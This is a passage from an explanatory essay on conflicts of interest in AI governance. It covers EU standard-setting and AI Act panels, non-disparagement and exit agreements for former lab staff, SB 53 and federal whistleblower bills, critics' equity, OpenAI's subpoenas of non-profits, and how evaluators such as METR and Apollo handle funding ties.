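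New legislation could go further. In October 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the EU's 2012 law on standards. It wants to cut the average time to write a standard from six years to four and to widen participation for smaller firms (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). The proposal also contains new requirements on transparency and inclusivity (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published with two other business groups, welcomes the aims but asks for stronger representation of small firms.

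### Independent chairs and a scientific panel

For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, the EU instead had independent chairs and vice-chairs lead the drafting of a voluntary code of practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. One of the Commission's selection criteria was that they have no financial or other interest that could affect their independence, impartiality or objectivity. The 13 people it appointed in 2024 included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former MEP Marietje Schaake.

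The chairs wrote the drafts, not the companies, but model developers could discuss them with the chairs in dedicated workshops that other groups could not attend. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that "Big Tech enjoyed structural advantages", as quoted in Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. The workshops made sense because developers know best what they can measure, but a published record would have let others answer the companies' arguments.

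The Commission evidently did not treat every donor tie as disqualifying. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had received grants from Open Philanthropy. This tie doesn't show that he drafted anything to please a funder.

The chairs finished the code in July 2025, which ended the part of the work with the strictest independence rule. Since then, a taskforce of companies that signed the code has discussed with the Commission's AI Office how to apply it. The Commission again appointed independent chairs for a second code, on labelling AI-generated content, and drafting began in November 2025.

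A scientific panel of up to 60 experts advises the AI Office on general-purpose models. Its members serve renewable two-year terms and can send the office a formal alert if they think a model poses a serious risk. The AI Act requires them to be independent of any AI provider and bars them from taking instructions from anyone. They must also publicly declare their interests, and the AI Office must have procedures for managing conflicts.

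These rules are stricter than JTC 21's, which makes sense because the panel judges particular companies' models. Its alerts have mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers of such models. Members must be independent of AI companies but not of foundations or campaign groups, so a member may declare a tie to a donor or movement and still serve. Like the code's chairs, the panel is too new for anyone to have measured whether its conflict rules affect its advice.

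### Twenty seats, three companies

Suppose a committee of 20 is writing a safety standard for frontier models. Three AI companies have two employees each on it. The other 14 members are academics, consultants, insurers and consumer advocates, but each company funds two of those members. A proposal needs at least two-thirds of the votes to pass, which means 14.

| Approach | What the committee would count | Outcome |
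|---|---|---|
| Individual participation, as at the IETF | 20 individuals | The ties may never come up |
| Balance by employer, under ANSI's one-third test | 6 company seats (30%) | The committee passes |
| Declared affiliation, as at the IEEE | 12 company seats (60%), if the money pays for the members' participation | Possible dominance |
| Cutting ties, as at the FASB | 8 members with no tie to the three companies | The other 12 must cut their ties or leave |

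Blocking a proposal takes seven votes, so the companies could not use their own six seats to block one that everyone else supported. With 12 votes, they could block any proposal and would need only two more votes to pass one. Two of the three companies would control eight votes, enough to block a proposal without the third.

This assumes that the funded members vote as their funders wish, and many wouldn't. Suppose each would have a 60% chance of supporting the companies without the money, and that funding raises this to 69%, as the link between exclusive company ties and votes on American drug committees might suggest. The six would then cast about 4.1 votes for the companies on average instead of 3.6, a difference a committee can tolerate. An agreement to vote together is a greater danger, so the committee should ask members whether they have promised to consult a funder before voting.

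The committee should also ask who has paid for each member's time or research in the past two years, and count each funded member as connected to the funder. A general research grant might not count as affiliation under the IEEE's definition, because it doesn't pay for the committee work. If the committee counted such grants anyway, it would have to replace six of the 12 connected members or add 16 unconnected ones to meet the one-third test. Replacing six is more realistic, because few fields could supply 16 more people who understand frontier models.

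The same count should apply to a foundation that wants AI development slowed. If it paid for six of the academics and consultants, they would appear unconnected under ANSI's categories, even though together they would have as many votes as the three companies' own employees.

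## What do former lab staff in advocacy groups still owe the lab?

Someone who leaves an AI lab for an advocacy group still has to keep the lab's secrets and may have promised not to criticise it. They may also own shares that they want to sell but can't. Confidentiality is mostly reasonable, but a promise not to criticise the lab is much harder to defend when their new job is to criticise AI companies.

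Suppose an engineer moves from Lab A to a group that campaigns for a licensing law. The engineer shouldn't publish Lab A's training methods or describe an unfixed security flaw, and few campaigners would want that. But a broad confidentiality agreement may also cover an internal email in which managers dismissed a safety warning. The engineer can say that labs cut corners on safety, but can't show a senator the email that supports the claim. If the agreement is vague, a cautious engineer will probably say less than it allows.

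A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism even when it is true and reveals no secret. Lab A can already sue over defamatory falsehoods and leaked secrets, so the clause mainly blocks accurate criticism. The engineer could not call Lab A's published safety plan weak, and people might take the engineer's silence for approval.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade departing staff to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or later broke it, could lose the equity they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars (quoted in Willison, 2024).

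Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

In reply to Piper's report, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign (Pixel Envy, *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Vox then obtained documents that let the company take equity back, some of which Altman and other executives had reportedly signed. Gizmodo noted that this complicated the executives' claims not to have known about the terms. Altman may well have been right that OpenAI had never used this power, but the threat of losing equity could still keep former staff quiet.

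On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed its exit papers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. Quartz reported that OpenAI would release former employees from their non-disparagement promises unless the promise was mutual. That exception could matter most for senior people, who are more likely to have negotiated a promise from the company in return.

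Because the agreements were secret, outsiders could not tell who was still bound by one. A forum post, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, listed former OpenAI staff in AI safety and policy jobs who might still be bound, then removed those who said they were free to speak. Those removed included METR's head of policy, the research director of what was then the UK AI Safety Institute, and Horizon's Remco Zwetsloot, all of whom said they had never signed. The method is clever because only people free of the original agreement could openly discuss it. But silence proves little, since people may not have seen the post or wanted to answer it.

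### What whistleblower law adds

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", objecting to broad confidentiality agreements. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

California dealt with part of this complaint in SB 53, a frontier AI law signed in September 2025. A frontier developer may not use a contract to stop certain employees from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. They may report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, according to the text on FindLaw. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates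 to the person who used it.

According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the danger must be a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also arise in one of a few ways, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. This protection covers only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, and nobody yet knows how broadly courts will read that. The protection leaves out contractors, whom labs often hire to test models.

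Any employee may report a breach of the law, and SB 53 made it illegal for large developers to mislead the public about how they manage catastrophic risks. The right to report such breaches may prove more useful than the protection for reporting catastrophic risks themselves, because it is easier to show that a lab has broken its published safety plan than to show that its model could kill more than 50 people.

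Proving retaliation is also hard. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and gave another reason, which she disputes. SB 53 helps in some such disputes. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the lab must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But a risk to child safety would probably not count as a catastrophic risk under the law. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a large lab, although the employee can also sue for damages.

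For advocates, the main limitation of SB 53 is that it does not list journalists, campaign groups or the public among those they may tell. Lab A's engineer could at most take the email about the safety warning to the attorney general, and could not safely put it in the group's next report. The section also protects "covered employees" without mentioning people who have left, so the engineer would have a stronger claim to protection if they reported the email before resigning. Sending secrets to officials rather than campaigners is a sensible compromise if the officials act on them. LawAI doubts that they always will, because the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when something is dangerous but legal.

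A federal bill, Senator Chuck Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would go further. It would protect people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. It would cover former as well as current employees, according to his office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

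In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, covering contractors too, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the idea its best chance of a vote. By mid-October the House had passed its defence bill, but only a committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). That month three House members introduced a broader bill to protect whistleblowers at any current or former workplace that the Federal Trade Commission oversees (Jan Schakowsky's office, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026).

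### Shares that a critic still owns

A former employee who is free to speak may still own shares in the lab that they cannot sell. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and now works at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had only occasional chances to sell her OpenAI equity. Barnes wrote that the company would not let her donate it or give it to a colleague, so in September 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to give away 80% of it. Such a pledge removes most, but not all, of the personal gain.

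Limits on share sales, like those on Anthropic's staff after its listing, are legitimate if they apply equally to everyone. A lab that decided person by person who may sell could punish a critic without cancelling any of their shares.

Jacob Coxon avoided this problem by resigning from Anthropic in September 2026, after four months there and two months before he would have received his first shares. When he resigned, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation."

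Coxon gave up shares that hype would have made more valuable, so the suspicion that warnings like his were "marketing hype" before Anthropic's listing doesn't fit him well. People who suspected this reasoned that a product that could end the world must be worth a lot. The British politician Darren Jones mentioned their view in a letter calling for a treaty, as Koopman reported in *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026).

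However, Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so a determined sceptic could say that he gained by damaging its rival, Anthropic. But he criticised both companies, and he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, which would be an odd thing to volunteer if he wanted to hurt it. His case shows how useful it is for critics to disclose exactly what they own, because readers can then test such suspicions against what the critics have said.

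In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio called on safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs. Most who do will have worked there longer than four months and will leave with shares. Advocacy groups that hire them will have to decide what to do about those shares.

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, hired Devin Kim as its president that June. He had been an early employee at Elon Musk's AI lab, xAI, where he led work on tools and infrastructure for its Grok models. His new job includes leading the group's research, some of which concerns political manipulation by AI. The group's announcement, *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026), does not mention whether he still owned xAI shares or would stay out of research on Grok.

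That omission isn't evidence of bias, and the group had good reason to want somebody who has built frontier models. But early employees often own a lot of equity, and readers of a study that ranked Grok against its competitors would immediately ask whether the new hire still had a stake in the lab. The group could have answered that with one sentence in the announcement.

### Who pays the critics?

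Labs suspect the opposite, that a critic works for a competitor. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that in August 2025 OpenAI served separate subpoenas on Encode, a non-profit that had worked on SB 53, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. A sheriff's deputy delivered both to Calvin's home at dinner time. Zvi's *OpenAI #15* quotes Calvin as saying that OpenAI wanted all his private communications about SB 53.

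OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. It demanded that The Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies, disclose every source of its funding, with dates and amounts, according to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI also asked about every former employee the group had spoken to and what they had discussed.

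OpenAI was in a lawsuit with Musk at the time. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said that Encode had sided with Musk early in the dispute and that the company was looking for conflicts of interest or links to competitors. He said it was standard procedure for a sheriff to deliver a subpoena, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. An OpenAI lawyer, Ann O'Leary, said the critics kept dodging the question of "who is really funding them". Calvin replied that Musk was not involved with Encode.

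O'Leary's question is fair, because lawmakers should know if an advocacy group takes money from a rival lab or one of its owners. But siding with Musk in a lawsuit is weak evidence that a group takes his money, and OpenAI could have asked about Musk without asking for a campaigner's messages about a bill. The request about former employees is the most worrying. Former employees, who may still own OpenAI shares, have good reason to stop talking privately to campaign groups if the company might read records of their conversations.

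A group can make such demands harder to justify by publishing a list of its large donors before anyone asks, including any investments in AI companies that the donors have disclosed to it. It can protect former lab staff by keeping few notes of what they say, but it must not destroy records once a lawsuit is likely.

### How some organisations handle these ties

METR refuses money from AI companies and gifts that frontier lab employees make or direct, so those employees can't give through a fund that someone else manages either. But it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the labs it studies. METR acknowledges this on its website and promises that its assessments of companies will disclose any conflict it could not remove.

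By contrast, Apollo Research, which also tests models, asks labs to pay the market price for its evaluations, on the grounds that inspectors in other industries get paid too. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result, bars the lab from also giving Apollo a grant or investing in it, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a lab out of that lab's evaluation.

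METR's policy gives labs less financial leverage over the findings, but it is expensive. METR has to compete with the labs for staff, as Barnes explained in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, and donors have to cover the extra cost. Apollo can charge for its work, but even a fixed fee gives an evaluator some reason to keep the customer happy. Under either policy, evaluators still need access to the models, and a lab can withdraw that access from a tester it dislikes.

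Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI, is stricter about its staff's investments. Staff may not hold shares in individual companies they cover or in AI-focused funds. A reporter married to someone at an AI company can't report on that company directly, but may write about its competitors if the article discloses the marriage. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* does not require reporters to disclose friendships.

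A campaign group could reasonably refuse lab money, bar people who speak or write for it from holding lab shares, and require those who cannot sell their shares to disclose them. Apollo's recusal rule would suit a researcher better than it would suit the group's president.

An advocacy group that hires former lab staff also needs rules for confidential information, because it could end up in court if a new recruit reveals a lab's secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how METR sorts sensitive information into six levels, from public to restricted within the organisation. A smaller group could tell recruits not to share a former employer's confidential documents, and send anyone with evidence of danger to a lawyer before they show it to colleagues.

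### Gifts from lab staff

When a lab employee gives money to an advocacy group, the group gains a tie to the donor and, indirectly, to the lab. Many people at the labs worry about AI risk and can afford to give, so METR's refusal to take such donations could be expensive. Cash is the easier case because, once the money has arrived, the group's income does not depend on the lab's share price, though the group may still hesitate to criticise the donor's employer.

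A promise of shares is worse, because the group can lose money when its advocacy succeeds. Suppose an employee of Lab A promises a group shares worth $800,000. If the group then wins a strict licensing law and Lab A's value falls by 30% as a result, the gift is worth $560,000, or $240,000 less. The group could avoid this by accepting only cash, or by selling listed shares on the day they arrive. It should also name the donor's employer when it publishes a large gift, since "an individual supporter" would hide the donor's connection to the lab.

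### What a contract can do

An advocacy group has more freedom than a government to choose its staff, but much less power over anyone else.

| Aim | Advocacy group | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Get rid of lab shares | Can make a sale a condition of any job | Usually needs a link to the official's duties, but in the US can postpone the tax on a sale |
| Prevent divided loyalties | Can bar staff from roles in a lab or a rival campaign | Must respect officials' freedom of association |
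| Punish a hidden tie | Can dismiss the person or sue | Can also prosecute in some cases |
| Free a recruit from a promise to a lab | Can only ask the lab to release them | Can pass a law that makes the promise unenforceable |

The last row matters most when a lab's agreement is secret. A group that asks recruits to list their non-disparagement agreements may be asking them to break one. The group can instead ask them to sign a statement that no agreement stops them from criticising an AI company. A recruit who can't sign might still do useful technical work, but shouldn't be the group's spokesperson on that lab.
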